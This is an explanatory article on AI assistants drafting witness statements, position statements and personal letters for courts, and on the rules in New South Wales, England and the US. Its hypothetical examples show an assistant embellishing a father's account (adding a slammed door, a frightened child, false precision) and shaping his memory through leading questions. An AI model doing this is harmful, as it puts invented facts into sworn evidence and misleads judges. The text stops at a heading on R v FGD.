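# AI help in writing statements for courts, parole boards and school hearings

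## What these statements do and who may help to write them

Courts, parole boards and schools base many of their decisions on written statements. A witness describes what happened, or a prisoner explains why a board can safely release him. Lawyers, relatives and friends have always helped people write these statements, and AI assistants now do so too. These assistants are general-purpose chatbots that draft, edit and advise in conversation with a user. Self-represented litigants, who conduct a court case without a lawyer, are among the people with most reason to use them (American courts call such litigants "pro se", and English courts call them "litigants in person"). The judges of England and Wales acknowledged in guidance of October 2025 that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some of these people have. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026),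 a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, quotes that guidance and adds that such use is inevitable.

How much help is proper depends on what the document is for, and the word "statement" covers several quite different things.

### One request, four documents

Suppose a father without a lawyer is due in the family court, where his former partner wants to cut his weekends with their daughter. He asks an assistant for "a statement for the judge", which could mean several different documents. He may need a witness statement about what happened at the handovers last spring, or a position statement setting out what arrangement he wants and why the law supports it. He may want to write a letter in which he owns up to his drinking and says what he has done about it. Or his former partner may have offered terms, and he needs a document accepting them.

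The first of these is testimony, a statement of facts that the signer offers as evidence from his own knowledge. *Local Civil Rule 56.2*, an American federal court rule, includes a notice for self-represented litigants that defines an affidavit as "a sworn statement of fact based on personal knowledge". The judge relies on the father having stood at the door and seen what he describes, and good writing can't make up for it if he didn't. If the assistant adds that the girl "was shaking" because frightened children shake in stories, the father is offering as evidence a detail that nobody has evidence for.

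A position statement is an argument about what the law is and what the court should do. This category includes motions, appeals and the "skeleton arguments" in which English lawyers outline a case before a hearing. The reader relies on reasoning that can be checked, since the judge can look up the cases and the other side can answer. It hardly matters who thought of a point, because a sound argument about the child's welfare is still sound if a neighbour suggested it.

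Personal statements include letters about drinking, apologies, parole letters, character references and victim statements. Readers value them as the signer's own expression and rely on their sincerity. An apology can be accurate in every fact and still be worthless because the remorse in it came from someone else.

Accepting the former partner's terms, signing a waiver and withdrawing an allegation are all legal acts, by which the signer gives up or changes a right. The wording can be boilerplate, and lawyers write most of it. The court relies on the signer having understood the terms and agreed to them freely, without the kind of pressure that lawyers call undue influence. A lawyer may write every word of a settlement, but under Rule 1.2(a) of the American model rules for lawyers, the client decides whether to settle. In a criminal matter, the client also decides what plea to enter, whether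 to waive a jury and whether to testify.

Real documents mix these kinds. The Civil Justice Council notes that an English "statement of case", the formal paper in which a party sets out a claim or a defence, asserts facts and often makes legal submissions too. The father's position statement will very likely contain an account of last spring, a request for alternate weekends and an apology on one page. It is therefore often useful to consider the purpose of each sentence, because an assistant that may safely improve his request could do damage by rewording his account.

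### Oaths, statements of truth and perjury

A person who makes an affidavit swears or affirms that its contents are true before someone with authority to take oaths. Many courts accept a signed statement instead. In American federal courts, the signer declares the facts "under penalty of perjury". The Second Circuit's *How To Appeal As A Pro Se Party* lets prisoners use such a declaration even for a detail as small as the date they put their papers in the prison mail. English civil courts use a "statement of truth", in which signers say they believe the facts in the document are true. Statements of case and witness statements include one but skeleton arguments do not, which fits the difference between testimony and argument.

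Perjury is, roughly, the crime of saying something on oath, or in a declaration of equal force, that matters to the case and that the speaker does not believe. English judges can also punish a false statement of truth as contempt of court if the signer did not honestly believe it. Both depend on what the signer believed, so an honest mistake is neither perjury nor contempt. But if a father signs six pages from an AI assistant without reading them, he, not the software, has vouched for facts he does not know are there.

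### Lawyers who draft for the signer

Witnesses do not have to write their own statements. The Council says that witness statements are, or ought to be, the words of someone other than the lawyer, but also that solicitors usually prepare them. Both can be true because the lawyer interviews the witness about what happened and writes a draft from the notes, which the witness then corrects and signs. Under English rules, the statement should be in the witness's own words so far as practicable (the own-words rule), and the Council accepts that a lawyer who transcribes what the witness said has complied.

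The strictest version applies to trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear the larger commercial disputes. Practice Direction 57AC lets a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting" a witness statement, but the content must come only from the record of the interview. The accompanying guidance discourages leading questions, and the lawyer signs a certificate. The need for such a rule suggests that lawyers' drafts had been drifting away from what witnesses said. It also shows the limits the law sets on a human drafter, who may organise the testimony and correct its grammar but must take the facts from the witness. A named person must also answer for how those facts were written down.

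VOLS, a New York organisation whose volunteer lawyers help women in prison apply for parole, has a guide that tells the lawyers to argue for release in a letter under their own name and to keep it separate from the client's personal statement to the board, which the guide calls her "direct voice". The client starts drafting the statement herself and, if she is comfortable with the idea, refines it with the lawyer over several versions. Even careful human helpers like these influence how remorse is worded. VOLS warns, for example, that commissioners may hear "I made a mistake" as dodging responsibility and may take "I made a bad decision" better.

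### Ghostwriting for people who appear alone

Ghostwriting is a harder case. The term here means writing a document that another person presents as his own without naming the helper. American authorities have disagreed for decades over whether a lawyer may ghostwrite for a self-represented litigant.

In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a lawyer who takes part in drafting an appeal brief must sign it. Arthur Duran, a New Mexico landowner, had lost a racketeering suit that grew out of a boundary dispute, and he appealed, apparently without a lawyer. His opponents complained that his former lawyer, Harry Snow, had written the brief. Federal courts read self-represented litigants' papers generously because those litigants have no lawyer, and the court objected that Duran was getting this allowance without needing it. It also objected that Snow had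 escaped responsibility for what he wrote by leaving his name off. Snow answered that he had helped at a much reduced fee. The court called that disingenuous, because a lawyer who chooses to work cheaply or for free must still do the work competently and sign it. It found that both men had made a misrepresentation, and it admonished Snow.

Six years later the ethics committee of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, reached the opposite conclusion. Its opinion, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), allows lawyers to help with written submissions without disclosing it, unless a local law or court rule requires disclosure. The committee rejected the point about judges' generosity, reasoning that a judge will recognize good work and have no obscurity to excuse, while bad work gives the litigant no advantage. It also reasoned that a lawyer's silence does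 not mislead the court unless the client claims to have had no help and that claim can be attributed to the lawyer. The opinion replaced the Association's 1978 view that the court had to be told a lawyer had helped, though not which one.

The dilemma is a good argument, because a court needs to read a complaint charitably only when it is muddled, whoever wrote it. The committee's argument about responsibility is weaker. The Tenth Circuit objected that a lawyer can avoid the duties that come with a signature by not signing. The committee replied that those duties bind only lawyers who sign, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

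*In re Fengling Liu* (2011), decided by the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit), concerned a lawyer who drafted petitions that her clients filed in their own names, mostly to meet a thirty-day deadline. A disciplinary committee thought this breached her duty of candour. The judges disagreed on fairly narrow grounds. None of their rules or precedents had forbidden it, respectable ethics opinions allowed it, the petitions were simple, and Liu had been trying to protect her clients' right to a hearing. They also doubted the Tenth Circuit's reading of the signature rule, which governs trial courts and requires the name of the lawyer on record, whoever did the drafting. They still reprimanded Liu publicly for letting cases lapse and for other failings. The judges drew on a 2010 count by the legal scholar Ira Robbins, which found that of twenty-four states that had taken a position,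 thirteen permitted ghostwriting, ten of them without disclosure, and ten others forbade it outright.

The judges in *Liu* recommended that their court consider a rule on undisclosed help from lawyers, and the court's current instructions contain one, so the case does not give lasting permission for such help. A self-represented party who files a paper that a lawyer wrote, wholly or in substantial part, must state at the top: "This document was drafted in whole, or substantial part, by an attorney." The paper need not name the lawyer unless the court orders it. The two appeals courts are therefore closer than the two cases suggest, since both want to know that a lawyer was involved and differ over whether the lawyer must be identified.

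The split continues elsewhere. The North Carolina State Bar agrees with the American Bar Association, except where a law or court order requires disclosure. Small clerical help may not count as ghostwriting. The ABA Journal's *Law firm that filled in petition blanks wasn't ghostwriting, 11th Circuit says* reports that a third appeals court, the 11th Circuit, lifted sanctions on a Florida firm whose employee had filled in the blanks of a client's bankruptcy form.

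These authorities apply to lawyers and mostly concern argument, which limits their relevance to AI. The Second Circuit's wording does not require litigants to disclose that a relative or a chatbot wrote their brief, though some judges now have separate orders on AI. The Tenth Circuit did write that it allows no "anonymous testimony" and likewise no ghostwritten briefs, but the comparison is loose. Testimony is worthless without a known witness, whereas an unsigned brief may be correct but leaves nobody to hold responsible. Courts care about that responsibility for its own sake. In *Publicola v. Lomenzo* (2022), the Second Circuit dismissed a self-represented man's appeal because he would sign only with a pseudonym, so nobody identifiable took responsibility for his papers.

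### Prisoners and McKenzie friends

Many people get help from someone who is not a lawyer. The leading U.S. case on this is the Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Avery* (1969). Tennessee barred prisoners from helping one another with legal papers, and it moved Johnson, who was serving a life sentence, to a maximum security building for breaking this rule. He challenged the rule in a document he called a "motion for law books and a typewriter".

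The Court reasoned that a state may not obstruct a prisoner's access to habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court tests whether a detention is lawful. Many prisoners could not read or write well enough to prepare a petition, and courts generally appointed a lawyer only after a petition had passed an initial review. For those prisoners, a ban on help from fellow inmates amounted to a ban on petitioning. Tennessee offered very little in place of that help. The warden sometimes let men look through the lawyers' listings in the Nashville telephone directory. So the state could not enforce its ban unless it provided a reasonable alternative, such as public defenders or supervised law students. Johnson testified that he would stop helping other prisoners if law students took over the work.

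The justices accepted that prison "writ writers" could threaten discipline and that their petitions often burdened the courts. They let states restrict the time and place of this work and punish anyone who took payment for it. But they observed that nonlawyers often, perhaps generally, prepare these petitions, and they would not let a state's power to reserve legal practice to lawyers defeat a federal right. In a concurrence, Justice Douglas attacked the profession's "closed-shop" attitude and thought much of the work needed no special legal talent.

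English courts came to tolerate similar help in a different way. A litigant may bring a lay helper to court, known as a "McKenzie friend" after a 1970 divorce case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Guidance* of July 2010, which two of the most senior judges issued for the civil and family courts, treats reasonable help of this kind as the litigant's right. The friend may give moral support, take notes, help with case papers and quietly give advice, but may not sign court documents, run the case outside court or address the judge. Litigants should tell the judge early who the friend will be, and the friend should provide a short summary of relevant experience and confirm that they have no interest in the case. A judge can refuse the help if it serves an improper purpose or if the friend is using the litigant "as a puppet".

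Those limits protect the litigant as much as the court. Keoghs' *Litigants in person and the rise of the McKenzie Friend* (2026) describes a recent London trial in which a McKenzie friend filed a 28-page skeleton argument and a 30-page application to postpone two days before the hearing, with case citations that were entirely fictitious. The friend, not the claimant, had signed the application. The judge refused it, rebuked the friend in the court's order and dismissed the claim, although the other side had admitted liability and offered to settle. Keoghs is a law firm that acts for defendants and has its own view of lay helpers, but that doesn't change the outcome of the case.

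### The case against a ban, and the lawyers' reply

A client who can afford a solicitor can talk for an hour, in no particular order, and get back a clear statement with dates and numbered paragraphs, while someone who can't afford one gets a blank form. One objection to banning AI drafting in courts is that it would deny the second person roughly what the first one buys. The opposing lawyer may also be using the same software. The Council proposed that lawyers' statements of case and skeleton arguments need no declaration about AI as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the Council kept to this after consultation.

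English judges recognise the objection. In a 2025 family appeal, a mother without a lawyer relied on an AI-written skeleton argument that cited nonexistent cases. The court held her responsible for the accuracy of what she filed, but Lord Justice Baker called it "entirely understandable" that people in her position turn to AI, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?*. *Johnson v. Avery* concerned prisoners and habeas corpus, so it applies here only by analogy, but it supplies the principle that anyone who takes away the only help people have should first offer them an alternative.

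Lawyers reply that a client pays for more than the writing. An English barrister or solicitor must not mislead the court or make a point that nobody could properly argue. If false material turns up, the judge can admonish the lawyer in public, make the lawyer pay costs, refer the matter to a regulator or the police, or begin proceedings for contempt. The judge can also ask the lawyer how a statement was written. An AI assistant has no licence to lose and no insurance, and it cannot testify about where a detail came from. Chantal-Aimée Doerries, then chair of the Bar, made a similar argument about paid McKenzie friends when senior judges proposed to ban their fees. Doerries told Counsel (2016), a barristers' magazine, that lawyers are "qualified, regulated and insured" and that the friends were none of these.

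Yet Legal Futures' *Paid McKenzie Friends should not be excluded from court* reports that the Bar Council's own researchers found the case for excluding paid friends had not been made. They also found that many litigants had to choose between a McKenzie friend and no support at all.

Professional accountability matters most for testimony. A judge who reads in a father's statement that the little girl was shaking cannot tell whether he saw it or the software added it, whereas a solicitor who drafts a statement has at least taken the notes and can lose a career over them. Accountability matters less for argument, because the judge can check a citation, though this takes time. It also cannot be a condition of all help, since fellow prisoners and McKenzie friends have never had it, and courts tolerate them provided that the litigant signs the papers and makes the decisions. But a McKenzie friend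 sits in the courtroom and the judge knows their name, so a judge who suspects that the friend is running the case can warn them or send them out. When an AI assistant has drafted the statement, the judge can question only the litigant.

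## Court rules on documents written with AI

Most courts with rules about AI treat testimony more strictly than argument. A litigant may usually draft a legal submission with an AI assistant if somebody checks the citations, but several courts forbid or discourage using one to prepare evidence. Courts disagree most about rewording, where an assistant improves the English in a witness's account without changing the facts.

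### Practice Note SC Gen 23 in New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia, has some of the strictest rules. Chief Justice Bell issued them as Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23, in a version that took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the note for that court and reproduces its text. The shared text lists ChatGPT and Claude among the programs it covers and sets the same limits for lawyers and people representing themselves.

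Under paragraph 6, tools that merely correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or help with formatting do not count as generative AI, as long as they do not otherwise generate substantive content. The exemption covers "technology or functionality", which suggests that what a tool is used for matters more than which tool it is, and that a chatbot used only to fix spelling could qualify. But chatbots asked to fix spelling often smooth the phrasing as well, which the exemption does not cover. A litigant who relies on it needs to compare the original and corrected versions line by line.

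The main ban, in paragraph 10, prohibits anyone from using generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements, character references, other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence or opinion, or anything else that a party tenders in evidence. An employer who asks a chatbot to write a character reference therefore breaks the rule even if she agrees with every word. The paragraph doesn't mention letters of apology, but it seems to cover one that a defendant tenders in evidence at sentencing.

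The same paragraph permits work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025) lists this among the clarifications of January 2025. The note does not define the phrase, but paragraph 9B allows AI to produce chronologies and summarise documents, so the father could probably ask an assistant to sort his text messages by date before he starts writing.

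Paragraph 12 of the note prohibits the use of AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. This covers rephrasing that leaves the facts unchanged. The ban on rewording affidavits is also in the court rules, because NSW legislation's *Uniform Civil Procedure (Amendment No 106) Rule 2025* (2025) added the same verbs to the rule on affidavits from 8 August 2025. The NSW Bar Association's *Amendment to the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules* (2025) explains that the change brought affidavits into line with witness statements.

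Paragraph 13 of the note requires an affidavit, statement or reference to disclose that AI was not used to generate its content, and it counts rephrasing as generating. If the father lets an assistant polish his affidavit and then signs the required disclosure without thinking about it, he has made a false statement in a sworn document, even if everything else in it is true. In exceptional cases, paragraph 15 lets a party ask for permission in advance to use AI for an exhibit or annexure, but not for the statement itself.

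The note is much less strict about written argument. AI may draft submissions, but under paragraph 16 the author must verify, in the document, that every case and statute cited exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must do the same for references to the evidence. Under paragraph 17, the author must not do this checking solely with a generative AI tool, so checking one chatbot's citations with another is not enough. Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law* refers people without lawyers to the courts' own lists of judgments and the Australasian Legal Information Institute to look up cases.

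Paragraph 9A covers material that a party obtained by subpoena, and material under a suppression order or a statutory ban on publication. Nobody may enter such material into an AI program unless they are satisfied that it will stay confidential and will be used only for that case and not to train a model. A litigant who pastes a whole court file into a public chatbot for a summary could break this rule, even without asking it to draft anything.

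Other courts in the state have followed. Chief Judge Preston's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) sets almost identical terms for the Land and Environment Court. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted SC Gen 23, with any later amendments, for all its proceedings from 12 January 2026. This probably affected more people than the original note did, because the Local Court hears most of the state's criminal cases, and defendants there often submit references from employers and relatives. Digital Watch's *Generative AI guidance issued by Australia's New South Wales tribunal* (2026) reports a similar rule at the state's civil and administrative tribunal, where parties may use AI to summarise and organise material but not to generate or alter evidence.

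### England's own-words rule

English civil courts have relied on an older rule that witness statements should be in the witness's own words. The rule appears in Practice Direction 32 and, in a stricter form, in Practice Direction 57AC. Neither was written with chatbots in mind. The Civil Justice Council quotes the White Book, the standard commentary on English civil procedure, which concludes that the emphasis on own words and personal knowledge "generally appears to preclude" using generative AI in drafting. This commentary does not bind courts, but a litigant would be unwise to ignore it. Practice Direction 57AC also applies to parties who have no lawyer.

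The Council had difficulty applying the principle to particular edits. Its paper treats correcting spelling and grammar as an "administrative use" that raises no concern. But it also suggests that a lawyer who used AI to improve a witness's grammar, or to find a better way of putting what the witness said, would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. Some people had suggested to the Council that automatic transcription might also breach the direction. The Council was content to allow transcription, but noted that unless someone has to keep the notes or recording of the interview, an AI-drafted statement can mislead the court and leave nothing to compare it with.

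In February 2026 the Council proposed requiring lawyers to declare that AI had not generated the content of a witness statement for trial. The proposal defined generating content with nearly the same verbs as the New South Wales note, including "rephrasing". Witness statements for other purposes, such as an application to postpone a hearing, would need only the name of the lawyer responsible.

The consultation closed in April and its outcome was published in July, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). Respondents disagreed about witness statements. Legal Futures reported that the working group accepted that many of the concerns were not new, and wondered whether statements of truth and cross-examination already dealt with them.

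### The final report of October 2026

The final report appeared at the end of October and kept the declaration, with two changes. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the witness would now make it, not the lawyer as in the February paper. The witness would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. The working group stressed that it cared about the result, not the tool, and Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular product. The group rejected a general duty on lawyers to identify their software and did not recommend making parties ask permission before using AI.

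None of this is law yet. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, would first have to issue a practice direction. Until it does, the own-words rule still applies.

Moving the declaration to the witness makes sense, because a solicitor can vouch for what happened in the interview but not for what the witness typed into a phone the night before. The new wording is more of a problem. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' worry that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. Suppose the father asks a chatbot what family judges look for, learns that they care how a child behaves at handovers, and so remembers to mention that his daughter was crying. He wrote every word himself and the crying happened, but the chatbot influenced what he included.

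The October wording may be looser on language than February's because, according to the legal press, it no longer mentions rephrasing. A witness might therefore honestly declare that an assistant had not changed the substance of their account, even if it had turned the account into formal English. That fits badly with the group's stated aim of ensuring that evidence comes in the witness's own words. The rule committee will have to choose between the October wording and that aim.

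### People outside the English proposals

The working group's terms of reference covered lawyers and expert witnesses. In February the Council explained that it was leaving self-represented litigants aside because they have no regulator and it did not want to discourage them from using something that may help them get access to justice. Requiring a declaration might at least warn a judge that the material could be wrong or fictitious, but people might ignore the requirement. The Council reached no conclusion, and the final report recommends that it and the rule committee consider guidance "as a matter of urgency".

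It is therefore uncertain whether the new declaration would bind the father if he sued someone and had no lawyer. He would be the main witness in his own case, so a duty on every witness of fact would cover him, but the group that proposed it was not asked to deal with people without lawyers.

The Council's remit is civil justice, so its proposals don't cover his family case, criminal trials, parole hearings or school discipline. In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal considered a witness who had prepared for cross-examination with AI, but it could only suggest that the police, the prosecution service and the criminal rule-makers look into regulation. Most people in England who ask a chatbot for "a statement for the judge" therefore fall outside the proposals. They still have to tell the truth. Under the judges' guidance of October 2025, a judge who suspects that a litigant used a chatbot may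 ask about it, ask what checks the litigant made, and remind the litigant that they are responsible for the document.

### Disclosure in the United States, Singapore and Australia's federal courts

In American federal courts, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs a paper certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The rule applies however the signer produced the paper. Some courts and individual judges have added requirements about AI, and the Civil Justice Council quotes two of these requirements.

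The federal trial court for northern Texas requires anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page under a set heading, and the judge may then order them to identify the passages. Judge José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in eastern Pennsylvania, issued a more demanding order in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a paper in Judge Arteaga's cases, whether or not they have a lawyer, must disclose it and identify exactly which portions contain generated content. They must also name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they have verified every citation. Breaking the order can lead to a fine or, for a lawyer, referral to the state bar.

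These American requirements take the opposite approach to the New South Wales one. A witness in Sydney must certify that no AI was used, while a litigant before Judge Arteaga may use it but must disclose it. The Texas rule concerns briefs, but Judge Arteaga's order covers any "other paper filed with the Court", which would seem to include a sworn declaration of facts. Disclosure is less useful in a declaration than in a brief, because a judge can look up the cases a brief cites but can't look up what a witness remembers.

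According to the Council, the Singapore courts' guidance does not prohibit AI in court documents and requires no statement from lawyers when they file. It emphasises accuracy, and the court may ask AI users to declare that they complied with the guidance.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* requires a person to disclose AI use in the circumstances it sets out, and whenever the court asks. The court announced the rules on 16 April 2026 in *Federal Court launch Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note*, which lists lower costs and access to justice among the possible benefits of AI.

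Parenting disputes go to a different court, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia. The court's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced its own direction on 29 May, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. If the father lived in Sydney, his affidavit about the handovers would come under that direction. If the police charged him with assault over an argument at one of those handovers, his statement about it would go to the Local Court and come under SC Gen 23. In May 2026, the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) listed separate protocols for six courts and tribunals in New South Wales alone. An assistant therefore cannot determine which rules apply from the user's country alone.

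The case for requiring people to disclose AI use in legal argument has grown a little stronger as the drafting has improved. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, Mach (2026) reports that Canadian judges find self-represented parties' filings cleaner but longer, which leaves the judges with more to verify. A neat document used to be some sign that a careful person had worked on it. But the Council warned that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be difficult to tell whether or how anyone used it. A duty to disclose could then cause delay and disputes about the disclosure itself.

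### One sentence under four sets of rules

Suppose the father types this about a handover in the spring:

"i got there about six i think and she come out crying no coat on and her mum never said nothing just shut the door"

An assistant that only corrects it might produce: "I got there about six, I think, and she came out crying with no coat on. Her mum never said anything, just shut the door." By putting a comma after "six", the assistant has decided that he was unsure of the time. If it had started a new sentence at "I think", he would have seemed unsure whether his daughter was crying.

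Asked to make the sentence sound professional, the assistant might write: "I arrived at approximately 6 pm. My daughter came out crying and without a coat. Her mother said nothing and closed the door." This adds no new facts, but it replaces "I think", which expressed doubt about his memory, with "approximately", which sounds as if he looked at his watch and rounded. "Closed" is also gentler than "shut".

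If a father asks an AI to make his statement stronger, it might write: "I arrived promptly at 6 pm. My daughter was distressed and had been sent out without a coat, and her mother slammed the door in my face." He had not said that he was prompt, that anyone sent his daughter out, or that her mother slammed the door.

No court has ruled on this sentence, so the table shows how each set of rules would apply to it, going by their wording. The English columns are for an ordinary civil trial, and the American column is for a sworn declaration in a case before Judge Arteaga.

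| What the assistant does | New South Wales (SC Gen 23) | England now | England, October 2026 proposal | Judge Arteaga's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts his messages by date before he writes | Yes, as preparatory work | Yes | Unclear, since this may "influence" content | Yes, probably with disclosure |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Yes | Yes, though doubtful under Practice Direction 57AC | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | Yes, with disclosure |
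| Rewrites the sentence in formal English | No | Probably not, because the words are no longer his | Unclear | Yes, with disclosure |
| Adds promptness, the sending out and the slam | No | No | No | Disclosure would not make invented facts lawful |

Singapore's guidance, as the Council describes it, seems to allow the formal version if it is accurate. No jurisdiction allows the father to swear that a door slammed if he does not remember it. If the door did slam, he can add that himself, and the assistant could have found out by asking him what happened next.

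The sets of rules differ on the formal version, which is also what people are most likely to ask for. A cross-examiner may well ask the father how he knows it was approximately six, and he will have to defend a word he did not choose. This risk is a reason for the New South Wales rule, which can look fussy when nobody has lied.

### Literacy, disability and a second language

A strict ban on rewording with AI does the most harm to people who write badly. A witness with severe dyslexia may have seen everything but be unable to write a clear account of it. Under SC Gen 23, he may not use an AI assistant to reword his account, and there is no procedure for an exception. The ban covers only AI, so a relative may still reword it, which puts him at a disadvantage if he has no educated relative to help.

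The exemptions partly answer this objection. New South Wales allows transcription and the Council did not object to it, so someone who can't write can dictate. The Council also exempted accessibility software, which SC Gen 23 does not mention. People working in a second language can write in the language they think in and have the statement translated, which is better than asking a chatbot to repair their English. English civil procedure requires a translation of any foreign-language witness statement, certified as accurate by the translator, and both versions should be available to check. The Council did not want to discourage unrepresented people from using machine translation. It asked whether the rules should permit publicly available tools for court statements if the party names the tool and the other side can check the result.

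Dictation does not help much when a witness has trouble putting events in order. Someone with a brain injury may give an accurate account that jumps between three evenings, and an exact transcript will do the same. A solicitor would rearrange the account and read it back. Under SC Gen 23, an AI assistant may prepare a chronology, and the witness could then dictate again with it in front of them. This is slow but keeps the statement in their own words.

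The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected to the declaration in the February proposal but did not ask for a wider exemption, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. The association agreed that trial statements should always be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than basic tasks such as correcting spelling or grammar. Its president, Matthew Tuff, called the declaration "overkill". The association feared that side disputes about whether someone had used AI would add cost and delay, and it pointed out that witnesses may rely on documents that AI had helped to produce. It wanted guidance instead. This is a fair criticism of the paperwork, and the concern about source documents applies more strongly to October's wording, "influenced". But a witness who struggles to write would face the same limits under the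 association's guidance as under the Council's rule.

The working group that drafted the February proposal included a representative from each of the two professional bodies, the Law Society for solicitors and the Bar Council for barristers, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*.

Courts could treat a reworded statement the way English procedure treats a translated one. A witness with a disability would file the AI assistant's version together with the rough original, typed or dictated, so the other side could compare them. The judge would have a readable statement and could still see that the witness originally wrote "I think".

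## How help with a statement can change what a witness remembers and says

The father's memory can change without anyone lying. If it had already shifted before he typed the rough version of his statement, comparing that version with the polished one is less useful. The comparison also can't show how his memory changes afterwards, as he rereads the polished version until he remembers events that way.

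Suppose a father talks through the handover of his daughter with an AI assistant before he writes his statement. The assistant asks whether she was frightened when she came out. He hadn't thought about it but answers "yeah, probably", and the assistant writes that she was frightened. He can't remember what happened between ringing the bell and the door opening, so the assistant adds a plausible wait of several minutes. He has said that he arrived at about six and also that he left work at six. The assistant changes his arrival to half past six, which removes the contradiction and also the judge's best clue that he is unreliable about times. It also leaves out his "I think". He then reads the statement over several evenings before the hearing. When the other side's barrister asks about his daughter, he may honestly picture her looking frightened, without knowing that the idea came from the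 assistant's question.

### What rewriting does to doubt and voice

The loss of "I think" is the easiest of these steps to measure. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models reword single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, and compared how certain each sentence and its rewording sounded. In one example, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

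Depending on the model, a simple request to paraphrase changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences and 37.5% to 64% of the scientific ones. Most of the models were one and a half to two times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the X-ray sentences. One model had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters because people who want a better statement often ask for several versions. Instructions in the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

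These sentences were not testimony, and the five models are not among the strongest now in use. Another language model did the scoring, but Belem and colleagues checked its scores against the judgements of 129 people and found that they matched the group's average more closely than a typical individual's did.

Rewriting also changes a narrator's voice. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured thirteen features of style. All three models moved all thirteen features in the same direction. First-person pronouns and contractions became rarer, and words became longer. The narrators also gave fewer explicit reasons for what happened and looked back on events from a greater distance. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice shrank the changes by about a third. The content mostly survived, by a rough computer measure of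 similarity in meaning, so the study is stronger evidence that rewriting changes how a story is told than that it changes the facts. But judges also weigh a witness's manner, and a father who says "I" less often sounds more like an observer than someone who took part in the events.

Even asking an AI to correct only the grammar of a statement may not be safe. Van Nuenen cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) in which prompts limited to grammar could still change the meaning substantially.

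### *R v Momodou* on honest and dishonest witnesses

English judges worried about helpers changing testimony long before chatbots existed. In February 2002 a major disturbance broke out at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre run by the company Group 4. Prosecutors charged several detainees, including Henry Momodou and Beher Limani, with violent disorder, and relied largely on evidence from Group 4's officers. The company's solicitors had arranged training for some of these officers. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), this included a mock exercise that closely resembled the real events.

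In *R v Momodou* (2005), the trial judge told the jury that the witness training was unlawful but let the case continue, and the jury convicted both defendants. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and explained why the law forbids witness coaching, which means rehearsing or shaping the substance of a witness's evidence.

The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) quotes the central passage on witness training, by Lord Justice Judge. He started from the rule that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other, because one may tailor an account to fit another's. He thought training posed a similar danger, even when a witness met alone with a trainer who knew nothing about the facts. The witness may sense, perhaps unconsciously, which parts of the account don't quite fit or are "not quite what is required of him". An honest witness may then change the emphasis to match what seems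 a more accurate or better remembered version. A dishonest one will quickly work out how to "improve" the story. He said the risk was constant, but did not say that either result was inevitable.

An honest witness whose memory has changed is harder for a court to deal with than a liar. Cross-examination may expose a liar who has learned lines, but the honest witness will sincerely defend the new version.

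English law allows witness familiarisation, which explains court procedure to witnesses without discussing their evidence. In *Regina v Salisbury* (2004), Mr Justice Pitchford accepted a course for witnesses because it taught them only about the process. He thought it would help them give a more coherent account and saw no unfair advantage in that.

The Independent's *Guidance on witness familiarisation in criminal trials* (2005) sets out the conditions that *Momodou* added for courses run by outside agencies. A solicitor or barrister should normally supervise, nobody involved should know about the case, and the organisers should keep all the written material. None of the material may resemble the issues in the trial or trigger the witness's recollection of events. If a witness starts to discuss the case, the trainer must stop the conversation and explain why.

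The law firm Dechert reads *Momodou* as applying equally in civil cases. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), from Proctor, a magazine for Queensland lawyers, notes that an Australian court applied the same passage in 2013.

An assistant can explain who sits where and who asks questions first without knowing anything about the case. Problems start when the user pastes in an account and asks what the other side will say about it. A supervisor on a witness familiarisation course would stop that conversation, but someone using a chatbot alone usually has no one to do so.

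### The halted rape trial in *R v FGD*

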